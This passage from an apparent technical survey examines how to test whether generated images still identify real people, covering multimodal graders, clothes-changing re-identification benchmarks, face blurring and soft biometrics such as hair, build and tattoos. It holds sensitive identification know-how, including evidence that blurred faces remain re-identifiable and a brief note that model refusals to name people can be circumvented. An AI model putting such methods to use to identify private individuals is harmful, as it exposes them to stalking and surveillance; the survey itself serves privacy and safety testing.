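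Shahgir and colleagues argue that the models attach a name to each famous face and then compare the names, a shortcut that fails for people the models can't name. They found good evidence for this with simple shapes, where teaching models made-up names for unfamiliar shapes improved matching. The explanation is less complete for faces. The group also compared the models' internal representations of the faces, without asking for an answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B this gave 92.8% for celebrities and 74.1% for unknown people, a gap about as large as the one in its answers. So the unknown faces were probably also harder for the model to tell apart in the first place. The test used only East Asian men, because the models recognized celebrities from that group more consistently than those from other groups.

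Either way, checking a grader on celebrities will probably overstate how well it recognizes a local teacher. The faces in this test were fully visible, and a picture of the teacher from behind would give the grader less to compare. *VLM2-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can link the same person across pictures, includes an experiment that kept only the face and cropped out distracting clothes and backgrounds. Almost none of the models improved, so distraction by clothing was probably not their main weakness.

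Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition*, asked open multimodal models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that a color picture and an infrared or thermal picture showed the same person's face. A face matcher built for such comparisons outperformed them on every type of image. Generated pictures are usually ordinary color images, so the gap may be smaller for them. But a rating from 0 to 100 is no easier to interpret than a cosine similarity until someone has measured its false accept rate.

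### Refusing to name someone

Developers train many multimodal models to avoid identifying people, so a model asked who is in a picture may not give a name even if it could. In tests by Xing and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 refused 2.8% of the direct questions about personal traits, Qwen2.5-VL 9.0% and InternVL3 53.7%. If a tester counted every refusal as a failure to recognize the trait, InternVL3 could not score above 46.3%, however good its vision was. A company could then make its image generator look safer by choosing a grader that refuses more often.

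*MMPB* (2025), a benchmark of personalization in multimodal models, reports that GPT-4o could answer "Unknown" when asked whether someone appeared in a picture, even after receiving a labeled reference picture of them. When asked why, the model cited safety rules, not a lack of ability. This is weak evidence that safety rules caused the answer, because a model generates explanations of its own training the same way it generates any other text. A tester could learn more by asking the same model to choose between unnamed reference photographs, which might not trigger the refusal.

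A benchmark's format can also make it impossible to tell from the score whether a model won't name a person or doesn't know the name. *FaceXBench* (2025), for example, includes questions that show a celebrity and offer four names, with no option to decline. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues handled this better by reporting an "acquire rate", the share of pairs for which the model returned a usable score. They left the other pairs out of their accuracy figures, which is reasonable as long as both numbers appear together.

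For a safety check, it makes no practical difference why a model doesn't name the person in a picture. A grader that couldn't recognize the singer and one with a rule against naming her would both pass a degrading picture of her as one of an unknown woman. *ThumbnailTruth* (2025) used multimodal models to detect misleading video thumbnails and found that the models misclassified some because they did not recognize a celebrity. These were older models, and current ones may do better.

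A model's refusal to answer gives the person in a picture little protection. Aufschläger and colleagues cite research in which refusal rates for questions about private attributes could drop to zero. Someone trying to identify the person can also choose a model that answers, so a tester measuring how recognizable the picture is should use one too.

### Naming someone from everything but the face

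A grader can also make the opposite mistake and name someone who isn't in the picture. A stranger with a silver braid and the singer's stage jacket might look like her from behind, much as a robot in a wig and gown reminded people of Vanna White. In a similar test, *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaced public figures' faces in famous photographs with synthetic ones, left the rest of each picture unchanged, and asked 36 multimodal models who was in it. Six models named the original person at least half the time, and the highest rate was 72.7%.

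Some models did this even when they could tell that the face was wrong. In one example, a model shown only the new face judged that it was not John F. Kennedy's, but when shown the full photograph, it inferred that the person was Kennedy and judged the photograph authentic. Kimi-K3, a large open model, could tell the new face from the original in 55 of 119 cases, but it still judged 63.6% of those 55 full photographs authentic.

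Bao and colleagues conclude that the models were recalling the famous photograph instead of examining the edited one. Another of their experiments supports this. They took photographs to which a false person had been added away from the main figure, cropped out the familiar composition, and gave the models the true event and date. All 21 models in the comparison then identified more of the forgeries than they had from the full photographs.

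For a test of likeness, though, naming Kennedy is not entirely wrong, because the edit changed only his face and left his body, suit and posture. The experiment doesn't show whether a model recognized him by these, as a good grader of faceless pictures should, or remembered the photograph and would have named him even with someone else's body there. The test suggested earlier for the singer, with the same stage and jacket but a different body, would distinguish these cases for a machine grader as well as for fans.

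Suppose a grader names the singer in 60 of 100 generated pictures of her from behind, and in 45 of 100 control pictures with another woman's body. Most of the 60 identifications are then probably due to the jacket and the stage. If the grader names her in only 2 of the controls, most are due to her body, braid and tattoo. Without the controls, the tester would report 60% in both cases.

A grader's failure to name the person is much weaker evidence. The grader may have refused, may recognize only famous people, or may be worse than the person's friends at recognizing her from behind. A tester can reduce this uncertainty by first trying the grader on real photographs with the heads covered, such as those in PIPA, and reporting its accuracy separately for same-day and different-day pictures. But PIPA's photographs have been online for years, so the grader may have learned some of them during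 training. New photographs of volunteers would be safer.

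## Benchmarks for re-identifying people from the whole body

In the photo albums that Oh and colleagues tested, a new day usually brought new clothes, a new place and new companions, so their results don't show how much each mattered. Research on person re-identification, mostly for surveillance, separates some of these effects. The images are crops around the whole body, often with a face too small or too badly angled to use, and several collections record who changed clothes between pictures.

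### Queries, galleries and average precision

A re-identification test starts with a query image of one person. The software turns the image into an embedding, as a face matcher does with a face, and ranks a gallery of images from other cameras by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. The usual benchmarks use closed retrieval, so every query has at least one true match in the gallery.

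Researchers normally report rank-1 accuracy, which depends only on the top image in each list, and mean average precision (mAP), which also depends on how high the other true matches rank. Suppose the query is an airport photograph of the singer from behind, and the gallery holds three more pictures of her, which the software ranks first, third and sixth. The precision at each of these ranks is the share of images up to that rank that show her.

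| Rank of the true match | Images of her so far | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

The average precision for this query is (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.72, and mAP is the average of this figure over all queries. If the second and third pictures were at ranks 50 and 100, the average precision would fall to 0.36. The search is a success under rank-1 accuracy in both cases, because the first picture is at rank 1.

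Rank-1 accuracy and mean average precision (mAP) suit different risks. Rank-1 accuracy measures how often the software's top match is correct, and a stalker with a folder of captioned photographs needs only one good match to put a name to someone. A high mAP is harder to reach because the software also has to find that person's other pictures, including those with an awkward angle, bad light or a different coat.

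### What the collections vary

Market-1501 is a standard benchmark for re-identifying people whose clothes stay the same. *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues, 2020) describes it as 32,668 images of 1,501 pedestrians, each recorded by up to six cameras in front of a campus supermarket. It has 3,368 queries and a gallery of 19,732 images. MSMT17 has the same design but more people, more cameras and larger changes in lighting.

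The query images in Occluded-Duke show pedestrians partly hidden behind cars, trees or other people, which makes it the nearest equivalent to a generated picture with someone half out of view. Its images come from DukeMTMC, which a Duke University team recorded with eight campus cameras. Duke took that dataset offline in June 2019, after press reports about its use in developing surveillance technology. The university found that the team had departed from the plan its ethics board had approved, by filming outdoors instead of in a defined indoor area and by putting the data on a public website without protection. Copies stayed in circulation, and Dietlmeier and colleagues still used a version in 2020. Scores on Occluded-Duke still depend on pictures of the same passers-by.

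In other collections, people change clothes. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Prompt Learning*, describe three ways of testing on them. A person's query and gallery pictures can always show the same outfit, always show different outfits, or show a mixture. PRCC has 221 people, each recorded by two cameras in one outfit and by a third camera in another. LTCC has only 152 people, but each wears 2 to 14 outfits. CCVID extends the problem to video.

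Celeb-reID-light, a set of paparazzi photographs of celebrities, is closer to what people ask image generators for. *Learning Instance-Adaptive Low-Rank Orthogonal Subspaces for Clothes-Changing Person Re-Identification* (2026) gives its size as 10,842 images of 590 people. No one appears twice in the same outfit. Unlike the people in the other benchmarks, the 512 people in VC-Clothes are characters from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

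The largest effort to identify people from a distance or from above is BRIAR, a program of the US intelligence community's research agency. According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), it aims to do this from 300 meters or more, through turbulent air, or from watchtowers and drones.

### When the clothes change

Re-identification benchmarks are close to solved when people wear the same clothes, but accuracy is lower when clothes change. In *Not All Starting Points Are Equal*, Metz, Hill and O'Toole (2025) adapted general vision models to re-identification with a deliberately simple training recipe. Their version of CLIP reached a rank-1 accuracy of 98.4% on Market-1501 and 73.3% on PRCC with changed clothes. Adding the similarity scores of four such models raised the PRCC figure to 78.3%. A model in *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reached 96.5% on Market-1501 and 86.8%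 on MSMT17. Its mAP was 92.5% on Market-1501 but only 46.2% on PRCC.

In *MINER*, Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026) improved existing models by retraining them on hard examples. Each training batch combines images of different people who look alike with images of each person in outfits that look as different as possible. A model that relies on clothes makes mistakes on these batches, so training pushes it toward features that stay the same when a person changes outfits. The best versions reached 74.5% on PRCC and 60.9% on LTCC with changed clothes. On Celeb-reID-light, the best version reached 77.2%, slightly below the 79.1% that Nir and colleagues list for a competing method. Celeb-reID-light's paparazzi photographs often show the face, so some of that accuracy probably comes from faces.

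Market-1501 and PRCC differ in more than clothing, so comparing them may give a misleading idea of how much clothes matter. Xiao and colleagues provide cleaner evidence because they tested a single model in all three ways on the same collections. Each cell gives rank-1 accuracy, then mAP.

| Collection | Same clothes | Changed clothes | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRCC | 100% / 99.5% | 68.0% / 60.0% | 99.6% / 82.7% |
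| LTCC | 89.2% / 75.4% | 53.6% / 27.2% | 81.3% / 49.3% |
| VC-Clothes (game characters) | 95.7% / 96.1% | 89.8% / 89.8% | 96.1% / 93.0% |

Changing clothes lowered rank-1 accuracy by 32 points on PRCC and nearly 36 on LTCC. The mixture column shows how rank-1 accuracy can hide this drop. On PRCC, a same-clothes picture nearly always ranked first, so accuracy stayed at 99.6%, but mAP fell by 17 points because the pictures in the other outfit ranked lower. A test of generated pictures would have the same problem if its gallery included the photograph the user had uploaded.

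The drop on the game characters was only about six points. A game draws a character from the same three-dimensional model every time, so proportions, hair and posture may stay more constant than in footage of real pedestrians. An image generator may lengthen the singer's legs in one picture and broaden her shoulders in the next, so the VC-Clothes result isn't good evidence that re-identification works on synthetic pictures in general.

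Xiao and colleagues' model also accepts a text hint about whether the clothes have changed. In a lower-resolution version, the wrong hint reduced rank-1 accuracy for changed clothes on PRCC from 67.0% to 61.4%. The model apparently weighs clothes differently depending on the hint, as heat maps of its attention also suggest. A tester who knows what the singer wore in the reference photographs could set the hint correctly for each generated picture, or leave it out.

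All these scores depend on suitable training data. Nir and colleagues, for example, trained a new model for each collection, using other people from the same collection. The CLIP-based model of Metz, Hill and O'Toole scored about 56% on PRCC before it was trained on that collection and 73.3% afterward. Training probably also explains why an older method, CLIP-ReID, scored 61.5% on changed clothes in PRCC when Xiao and colleagues ran it and 17.5% when Nir and colleagues did. A ready-made model applied to a new image generator's output would probably score nearer the lower figure in each pair.

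Using closely related models, Metz, Hill and O'Toole report a rank-1 accuracy of 97.5% on DeepChange, a large collection from real surveillance cameras, while Nir and colleagues report 66.8%. Better training alone is unlikely to explain this 31-point gap, so the two teams may also have used different rules for which gallery images count as valid matches.

### Blurring and blacking out the face

Dietlmeier and colleagues tested how much re-identification depends on faces. They ran a face detector on five datasets, including Market-1501 and the Duke data, and blurred every face it found. They then tested six models on the original and blurred images. Average rank-1 accuracy fell from 66.7% to 65.5%, and recovered to 66.3% when they retrained the models on blurred images. On Market-1501, the strongest model's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 95.0% with blurring, and to 94.6% when they set all the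 face pixels to zero instead.

Part of the reason is that these pictures showed little facial detail to begin with. Images in VIPeR, one of the five collections, are 48 pixels wide and 128 high, and at its default setting the detector found a face in only 5.7% of the pictures from one of the two cameras. The detector also missed about a tenth of the faces in Market-1501, so those faces stayed unblurred.

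Dietlmeier and colleagues conclude that researchers can safely anonymize such collections by blurring faces, which holds if the goal is to keep the data useful for research. But the same results show that blurring barely protects people from re-identification, since software can still find them from the rest of the body and their clothes. *Realistic Full-Body Anonymization with Surface-Guided GANs* (2022) found the same weakness when evaluating privacy. A re-identification model still reached a rank-1 accuracy of 82.1% on Market-1501 after the faces were removed. Replacing the whole body with a generated one protected people about as well as masking it out.

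In *Low-Latency Video Anonymization for Crowd Anomaly Detection* (2024), masking everyone in Market-1501 cut rank-1 accuracy from 94.2% to 4.8%. Some of the remaining signal came from things people were carrying, since mAP fell from 0.015 to 0.006 when the masks also covered items such as handbags, umbrellas and phones. These scores are small, but a distinctive handbag in a generated picture could link it to a photograph in the same way.

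Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* that people kept the same clothes in nearly all the data that Dietlmeier and colleagues used. The clothing may have made up for the missing faces, so the team repeated the test on datasets in which people changed clothes, using four networks they had trained on 1.9 million whole-body images. They put a black box over every face that a detector found and left images with no detected face unchanged.

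The face mattered more this time. Accuracy fell for all four networks on most measures, and it fell further on HumanID, a harder set of videos of people walking, than on PRCC. The stronger networks lost less accuracy. Rank-1 accuracy and mAP fell more than rank-20 accuracy, the share of searches with the right person among the top twenty, so the face seems to have helped mainly in choosing between a few similar-looking candidates. The measured losses are probably underestimates, because pictures with undetected faces were left unchanged.

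The same team then gave the body networks only cropped faces. The networks had no special training on faces but could recognize them to some degree. On a well-known set of clear face photographs, two of the four networks separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs better than a dedicated face matcher did, although all four were much worse at finding the right person in a gallery. A "body" score for a generated picture with a visible face is therefore partly a face score. To measure what hair, build and clothes contribute, a tester has to cover the face.

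Evidence from two other settings suggests how well matching can work with almost no face. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) uses surveillance images of people in modest dress, many with partly covered faces. Blurring the faces reduced accuracy only slightly, a whole-body model outperformed ArcFace, and combining the two worked slightly worse than the body model alone. Nir and colleagues also entered their method in a 2026 competition with overhead cameras, which don't show faces at all. It reached a rank-1 accuracy of 99.8% on color images and 97.2% on depth images, which record distance but not color. But the people wore the same clothes throughout, and a hat or a wide coat has a recognizable outline even without color.

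### Face, body shape and gait at a distance

The BRIAR data can be used to compare the face with other cues on the same people. The gallery includes indoor photographs and videos, and the queries include outdoor videos taken from up to a kilometer away and from steep angles. People also change clothes between recordings. In *AttriBE*, Pal, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the data to examine which bodily attributes re-identification models encode. They analyzed a subset of 2,077 people and report that the participants gave informed consent.

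Liu, Chimitt and colleagues built FarSight for these recordings (*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, 2025). It has separate models for the face, body shape and gait (how a person walks). Another component estimates how reliable each cue is in a given recording and weights the models' scores accordingly when combining them.

The BRIAR protocol divides the difficult recordings, mostly taken from far away or high up, into two sets. In the "face-included" set, faces are visible on heads at least 20 pixels high. In the "face-restricted" set, faces are covered, too small or otherwise unusable. The table gives the verification rate at a false accept rate of 0.001 and the miss rate in open search. To measure the miss rate, Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of searches for people not in the gallery returned anyone, then counted how often the system failed to return a person who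 was in it.

| Cue | Verification, face included | Verification, face restricted | Missed in open search, face included | Missed in open search, face restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 66.4% | 30.7% | 57.1% | 82.5% |
| Body shape | 55.4% | 47.8% | 83.1% | 86.6% |
| Gait | 66.3% | 61.2% | 75.9% | 78.3% |
| All three | 83.1% | 65.0% | 44.9% | 69.3% |

When the face was unusable, the face model's verification rate fell by more than half, while the rate for body shape fell by about 8 points and the rate for gait by about 5. Combining the cues added almost 17 points to the best single cue's rate in the face-included set but fewer than 4 in the face-restricted set. The face model still accepted 30.7% of the true pairs in the face-restricted set, so some of those recordings must have contained a little facial information.

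Gait is the strongest cue when the face is unusable, but measuring it takes a sequence of frames. A generated still of the singer shows her posture but not her gait, so the body-shape row is a better guide to how well such a system could recognize her from it. Even that row may overstate accuracy on a still, because each BRIAR query is a whole video segment. Gait would matter for a generated video if the generator had copied her walk. Some generators now accept reference videos, but a model working from a single photograph would have to invent the walk.

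With faces restricted, the combined system placed the right person among the top 20 in 91.0% of searches of a gallery of about 880 people. In open search, however, it missed 69.3% of the people it should have found, because the right person's score was too weak to separate them from people who weren't in the gallery. Open search is more relevant to a safety test, since many generated people resemble no one in particular. When NIST tested open search on a different BRIAR gallery, FarSight missed 32% of people, compared with 53% and 66% for two commercial systems.

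More recent work has improved accuracy on still images. Metz, Hill and O'Toole combined four models, which together accepted 63.7% of same-person pairs in a BRIAR test set at a false accept rate of 0.001, compared with 44.6% for the best earlier method they list. They used whole-body images and did not cover the face.

Systems that combine cues need a rule for a missing face, just as safety tests do. *TransFIRA+* (2026) rescales each similarity so that pairs of strangers average zero, then gives a missing face a score of zero, the same as an average stranger. Suppose the system adds the face and body scores and the threshold is 5. A picture of the singer with a face score of 4 and a body score of 2 passes, but the same picture taken from behind gets only the 2 for her body and fails. This rule is reasonable for a police search, where a false match can harm an innocent person, but in a likeness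 test it would make pictures without a face more likely to be judged "no match".

*Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification* (2026) combines ready-made face, body and gait models and tests the combination on CCVID and another video collection. Its evaluation handles strangers more carefully than most clothes-changing benchmarks do. In each of ten runs, a random 20% of the people have no correct match, so the system has to reject them.

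Distance also causes errors. Methods for re-identifying people who have changed clothes mostly rely on sharp images, and *SAS-VPReID* (2026) warns that they may fail when extreme blur and low resolution hide the bodily details they need. Generated images are usually large and clear, so re-identification should be easier on them than on BRIAR.

### Running re-identification on generated pictures

A re-identification model needs neither a face nor a famous name, so it could score the pictures that face matching skips, including pictures of private people. However, no one seems to have published a study that runs such a model on generated pictures of real people to test whether those people are still recognizable with the face hidden.

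The closest study is *Beyond Facial Consistency* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as *Two-Stage Prompt Learning*. The researchers gave 14 systems, including their own, full-body photographs of people with prompts for new scenes. They scored each result against the photograph with ArcFace and with TransMatcher, a re-identification model. Because they wanted a generator that preserves a person's whole appearance, they treated higher scores as better.

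| System | Face score | Re-identification score |
|---|---|---|
| EasyControl | 0.07 | 0.897 |
| InstantCharacter | 0.15 | 0.912 |
| InfiniteYou | 0.75 | 0.885 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.85 | 0.929 |

Across all 14 systems, face scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.85, but re-identification scores ranged only from 0.885 to 0.929. InfiniteYou preserved faces well but often changed the clothes, and it had the lowest re-identification score, so the re-identification model, TransMatcher, does seem to have responded to clothing. The paper gives no scores for pairs of different people, so 0.90 could mean a close likeness or could be what TransMatcher gives any two standing people.

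The second possibility is realistic. Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *TransFIRA*, found that the raw similarities from a body recognition model crowded together near 1, for the wrong people as well as the right one. They had to stretch the scale before the scores were useful. Their method avoids depending on a single similarity. It averages the embeddings of each person's gallery pictures into a center, and then compares a new image with all the centers:

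separation = similarity to the person's own center − similarity to the nearest other center

Tu and colleagues call an image recognizable if the separation is above zero, meaning the model would choose the right person. Suppose a generated picture of a singer has a similarity of 0.93 to her own center and 0.91 to that of the nearest other performer. The separation is 0.02, so the picture counts as recognizable. If her sister joins the gallery with a similarity of 0.94, the separation becomes −0.01 and the picture no longer counts, although the picture itself is unchanged. They stress that recognizability in this sense is specific to one model. That model's yes or no is much less informative than the probability that a person would name her.

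Ranking against a gallery has already worked for generated animals. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) uses each generated picture as a query and checks whether real pictures of the right individual rank highest. In one example, the generated picture of a zebra had nearly the same layout and background as the reference photograph, so general similarity scores such as CLIP's were almost perfect. But the generator had lost the zebra's distinctive stripes, and the ranking correctly gave the picture a low score. The singer's tattoo could serve the same purpose as the stripes, if the re-identification model can detect it. Models trained on Market-1501 may miss it, because the dataset's images are only 64 by 128 pixels and a small tattoo would probably be too blurred to recognize.

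Researchers who anonymize pictures also run re-identification on partly generated people, as Aufschläger and colleagues did after replacing pedestrians with new ones. They want low scores, but a low score doesn't always mean the person is hard to recognize. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that re-identification depended heavily on the colors in the image, and that even a slight color change could be enough to make the model fail. Image generators often change colors, so a golden sunset over the stage could lower the singer's score without making her any harder for her fans to recognize.

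The model's output may also depend on where a picture came from. Metz, Hill and colleagues found that a simple linear model could predict from a body embedding which dataset the image came from. The embeddings of generated pictures might therefore be close to one another and far from those of all camera footage, whoever the pictures show. If so, low similarity between a generated picture and a real photograph would be weak evidence that they show different people, and high similarity between two generated pictures would be weak evidence that they show the same person.

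The people in these collections also differ from those a likeness test has to protect. Many are pedestrians filmed as they passed a camera, and the BRIAR participants are volunteers. Even the larger collections are small for a search for unprompted likenesses. LaST, one of the largest, has 10,862 people. At the false accept rate of 0.001 used for BRIAR, comparing one generated picture with 10,000 strangers would produce about ten false matches. Most people in the collections also look fairly ordinary, so average scores may understate how easily software could pick out someone with a distinctive feature, such as a waist-length silver braid.

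Finally, the benchmarks measure linking, or matching an image to other photographs of the same person. A successful search doesn't show whether the singer's brother would recognize her in the picture without photographs to compare it with. He knows how she stands and what she never wears, and the galleries don't contain that information.

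## Soft-biometric studies of hair, build, marks and gait

A re-identification model gives one score for the whole body, so a tester can't tell whether a match came from a person's braid, build or jacket. Research on soft biometrics examines such cues separately, which makes it possible to estimate how much each one helps identify someone.

### Adding weak evidence to strong

Police used soft traits long before computers. In nineteenth-century France, Alphonse Bertillon devised a system for identifying criminals and kept a card on each person. The cards listed height, build, complexion, measurements of the head, right ear and left foot, and "peculiar marks" such as birthmarks, scars and tattoos, according to *What Else Does Your Biometric Data Reveal?*, a 2015 survey by Dantcheva, Elia and Ross.

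Jain, Dass and Nandakumar (2004), in *Soft Biometric Traits for Personal Recognition Systems*, revived the idea for automated recognition. They noticed that many systems recorded people's sex, age and height at enrollment but then did not use them. On a database of 263 users, adding sex, ethnicity and height improved the performance of a fingerprint system by about 5%. They did not expect such traits to identify anyone by themselves, because many people share them and some change over time.

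The two kinds of evidence combine through Bayes' rule, as Dantcheva and colleagues set out:

P(w_i | x, y) = p(y | w_i) · P(w_i | x) / Σ_j p(y | w_j) · P(w_j | x)

Here w_i is one of the people on file, x is the evidence from the strong identifier, and y is the soft trait. Suppose the singer's face is turned so far that a face matcher gives her a probability of 0.40 and another performer 0.60. The picture also shows a waist-length silver braid, which appears in 90% of the singer's photographs and 1% of the other performer's. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36 for the singer and 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006 for the other performer, so the probability that the picture shows the singer rises to 0.36 / 0.366, or about 98%.

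If the face is hidden, the braid is the only identifying evidence. Suppose 1,000 performers are equally likely to be the person shown, and each of the 999 besides the singer has a 1% chance of having such a braid. The singer's probability is then only about 8%, a large gain on one in a thousand but far from an identification.

### Identifying power in bits

A trait's identifying power depends on how rare it is. The digital rights group EFF explains how to express this in bits:

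bits = −log₂(probability that a random person has the trait)

A trait that half the population shares provides one bit of identifying information, and each further bit halves the number of candidates. It takes about 33 bits to single out one person among everyone alive, and about 20 in a city of a million.

In this invented example, a generated picture shows a local teacher from behind, and a viewer can make out four of his traits. The table gives the number of candidates left in a city of a million, first assuming the traits are independent and then assuming some plausible correlations.

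| Trait | Share of everyone | Left if independent | Share of those still left | Left if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |
| Tall | 1 in 5 | 100,000 | 2 in 5 | 200,000 |
| Heavily built | 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 2 in 5 | 80,000 |
| Shaved head | 1 in 20 | 500 | 1 in 10 | 8,000 |

If the four traits were independent, they would supply 11 bits and leave 500 people. But most tall people and most people with shaved heads are men, so learning that the teacher is tall adds less information once we know he is a man. With these correlations, the traits supply only 7 bits and leave 8,000 people. In an extreme case from EFF, someone's star sign supplies 3.58 bits alone but none if we already know their birthday.

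Suppose the teacher also has a neck tattoo that only 1 person in 100,000 has. The tattoo provides 16.6 bits, more than the other four traits combined even if they are independent, and narrows the pool to about 10 people. Bits measure how rare a mark is, but not how many observers know whose it is. Brophy's tiger tattoo probably provided more than 20 bits, yet the jury rejected his claim.

The number of bits also depends on the population. If 1 in 50 people in one town and 1 in 5,000 in another have red hair, that trait provides 5.6 bits of identifying information in the first town and 12.3 in the second. A picture from behind is therefore more identifying for people who look unlike most of their neighbors.

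Errors in reading the traits also matter. Investigators often use soft traits to filter a large gallery before searching it, and Dantcheva and colleagues point to a trade-off between how much a filter removes and how reliable it is. If software reads each of the teacher's four traits correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all four right only 66% of the time. A filter that requires all four to match would then discard him in about a third of searches.

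According to the same survey, software has estimated sex from faces with up to 99.3% accuracy in controlled settings, but it does much worse in realistic ones. Accuracy also varies with age and race, partly because physical differences between the sexes are pronounced only in adults.

### Hair

Hair is probably the most visible non-facial cue in a picture taken from behind, and it can be both distinctive and temporary. Bui-Huynh, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-Modality Dual Face—Hair Retrieval*, built a benchmark that separates hair from the face. Each query combines a photograph of one of 500 people with a hairstyle, which is either shown in a picture or described in words, such as a loose copper updo. The software must find that person with that hairstyle among about 106,000 images. These include the same people with other hairstyles and many strangers with similar ones, so neither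 the face nor the hair is enough alone.

Their own system uses ArcFace for the face and CLIP for the hair. A separate hair model makes sense because face matchers learn to ignore haircuts. But the benchmark always supplies a face, so it doesn't measure how many people could be recognized by their hairstyle without seeing the face.

Hair is also better evidence of identity when pictures were taken a week apart than when they were taken a decade apart. Wang and colleagues treat hairstyle as part of an appearance that can vary while the person stays the same. The singer's braid might give ten bits of identifying information to someone comparing pictures from the same tour, but very little to someone comparing them with her school photographs. It could still help fans recognize her if they remember her mainly from the years when she wore it.

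### Height and build

In *Comparing the face to the body, which is better for identification?*, Lucas and Henneberg (2016) used eight facial and eight body measurements of 3,982 people from a US Army survey. They added measurements one at a time until no two people shared the same combination, which took fewer measurements for the body than for the face. With all eight body measurements, they estimated the probability of a duplicate at around 10⁻²⁰, which they compared with fingerprints.

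That probability corresponds to 66 bits, twice what it takes to single out anyone alive, and the sample cannot support it directly. The 3,982 people form about 7.9 million pairs, and finding no duplicate among them suggests a rate below roughly 1 in 2.6 million. The much smaller figure must therefore come from a model. If that model multiplies the frequencies of separate measurements, the result may contain the same mistake as the first half of the table above, since people with long legs also tend to have long arms. Soldiers probably also vary less in age and fitness than the public.

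A picture gives much rougher measurements than a tape measure. If heights in a group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 centimeters, knowing someone's height to the nearest centimeter gives about 4.9 bits of information, but knowing it only to within a 10-centimeter band gives about 1.5. A generated picture may not even allow that, because nothing in it has a true size. A viewer can compare a singer's height with a microphone stand, but the generator also invented the stand. Proportions such as leg length relative to the torso are more useful. *A frequentist estimation of duplicate probability as a baseline for person identification* observes that the value of proportions in footage with hidden faces depends on how likely two people are to share them.

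Lucas told InDaily (*New way to identify anyone on earth*, 2014) that body measurements can still be made out through clothing, and that movement makes the outline easier to see. Lucas also warned that circumferences change when someone gains weight or muscle, so they are poor evidence over long periods.

### What body-recognition models encode

Re-identification models learn to measure people's build without being explicitly trained to do so. In *AttriBE*, Pal and colleagues used 704,999 frames from the BRIAR recordings to estimate how much three such models encode about sex, body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height), and pose. They split pose into yaw (how far the person has turned from the camera) and pitch (the vertical angle).

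They measured encoding by mutual information, which is how much an embedding reduces uncertainty about a trait:

I(embedding; trait) = H(trait) − H(trait | embedding)

The first H is the uncertainty about the trait without the embedding, and the second is the uncertainty with it. To estimate the difference, the researchers trained a small network to distinguish real pairings of embeddings and traits from shuffled ones. The more easily the network could tell them apart, the more information the embedding contained about the trait.

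In the final layer of all three models, BMI had the highest estimate, followed by pitch, sex and yaw. In the PFD model, the estimate for BMI rose from about 0.6 in the early layers to more than 1.2 in the last. These values appear to be in natural-logarithm units, in which case 1.2 is about 1.7 bits, or enough to sort people into three or four groups by build. The estimate for yaw peaked in the middle layers and then fell. During training, it dropped to almost zero in SemReID, the model that identified people best.

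If a model's embedding hardly depends on which way someone faces, a tester should be able to compare a generated back view with a frontal photograph more safely. The strong encoding of build is more of a problem, because if a generator slims the singer down, the model may treat her as someone else even though her fans still recognize her by her braid.

The ranking of the traits is less informative than it looks because the maximum possible mutual information differs between them. Sex has two values here, and with 887 men and 1,190 women its mutual information can't exceed about 0.68 however well a model encodes it, while BMI has no such limit. Pal and colleagues advise caution when comparing traits for this reason.

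A repeat of the analysis with SemReID used 251 people filmed in visible and infrared light. BMI and pitch scored about the same, at 2 to 2.5, followed by yaw and age, with sex far behind. Identity scored between 4 and 6, so the embeddings contained much more than build. The highest possible score with 251 people is 5.5, so some of these estimates must be too high.

Pal and colleagues argue that encoding build is not necessarily bias, because body shape helps distinguish people. They want models to use it without depending on it too heavily. They measured what the models encode, not how often the models confuse people in each group, so the study can't show whether, for example, heavy people get more false matches.

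### Tattoos and scars

NIST has tested tattoo-matching software twice, using law enforcement photographs. In the first test, the best system put the right tattoo among its top ten results in 99.4% of searches, but the gallery held only 4,375 tattoos. *Tattoo Recognition Technology* (Ngan, Quinn and Grother, 2015) reports 97% when the search image showed only part of a tattoo and 36.5% when it was a sketch or another kind of image.

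*Tattoo Recognition Technology* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2018) describes the second, more realistic test. Twelve algorithms from two developers, MorphoTrak and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, searched 100,000 tattoos. The table gives the best result for each kind of search.

| Search image | Right tattoo in top ten |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 72.1% |
| Photograph cropped around the tattoo | 84.8% |
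| Sketch of the tattoo | 40% |

Cropping fixed nearly half of the misses, so the software often failed because it couldn't locate the tattoo. Small size was a major cause of failure. When a tattoo filled 1% or less of the picture, every algorithm left the right match out of its top 300 more than 60% of the time.

The singer's swallow tattoo could easily be that small. Suppose she is 170 centimeters tall and fills 90% of the height of a generated picture measuring 1,024 by 1,536 pixels. A tattoo 8 centimeters across would then cover about 65 by 65 pixels, or 0.3% of the picture. If the picture showed only 50 centimeters of her back from top to bottom, the tattoo would cover almost 4%. A crop that removes her head may therefore make her easier to identify by her tattoo.

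A generated tattoo also differs from the photographs in NIST's main test, because the generator has redrawn it and may have changed the wings or the angle. The 40% for sketches may therefore be a better guide than the 84.8% for photographs. Reviewing more results helped with sketches, though, and the best system had the right tattoo in its top 300 in 71% of sketch searches.

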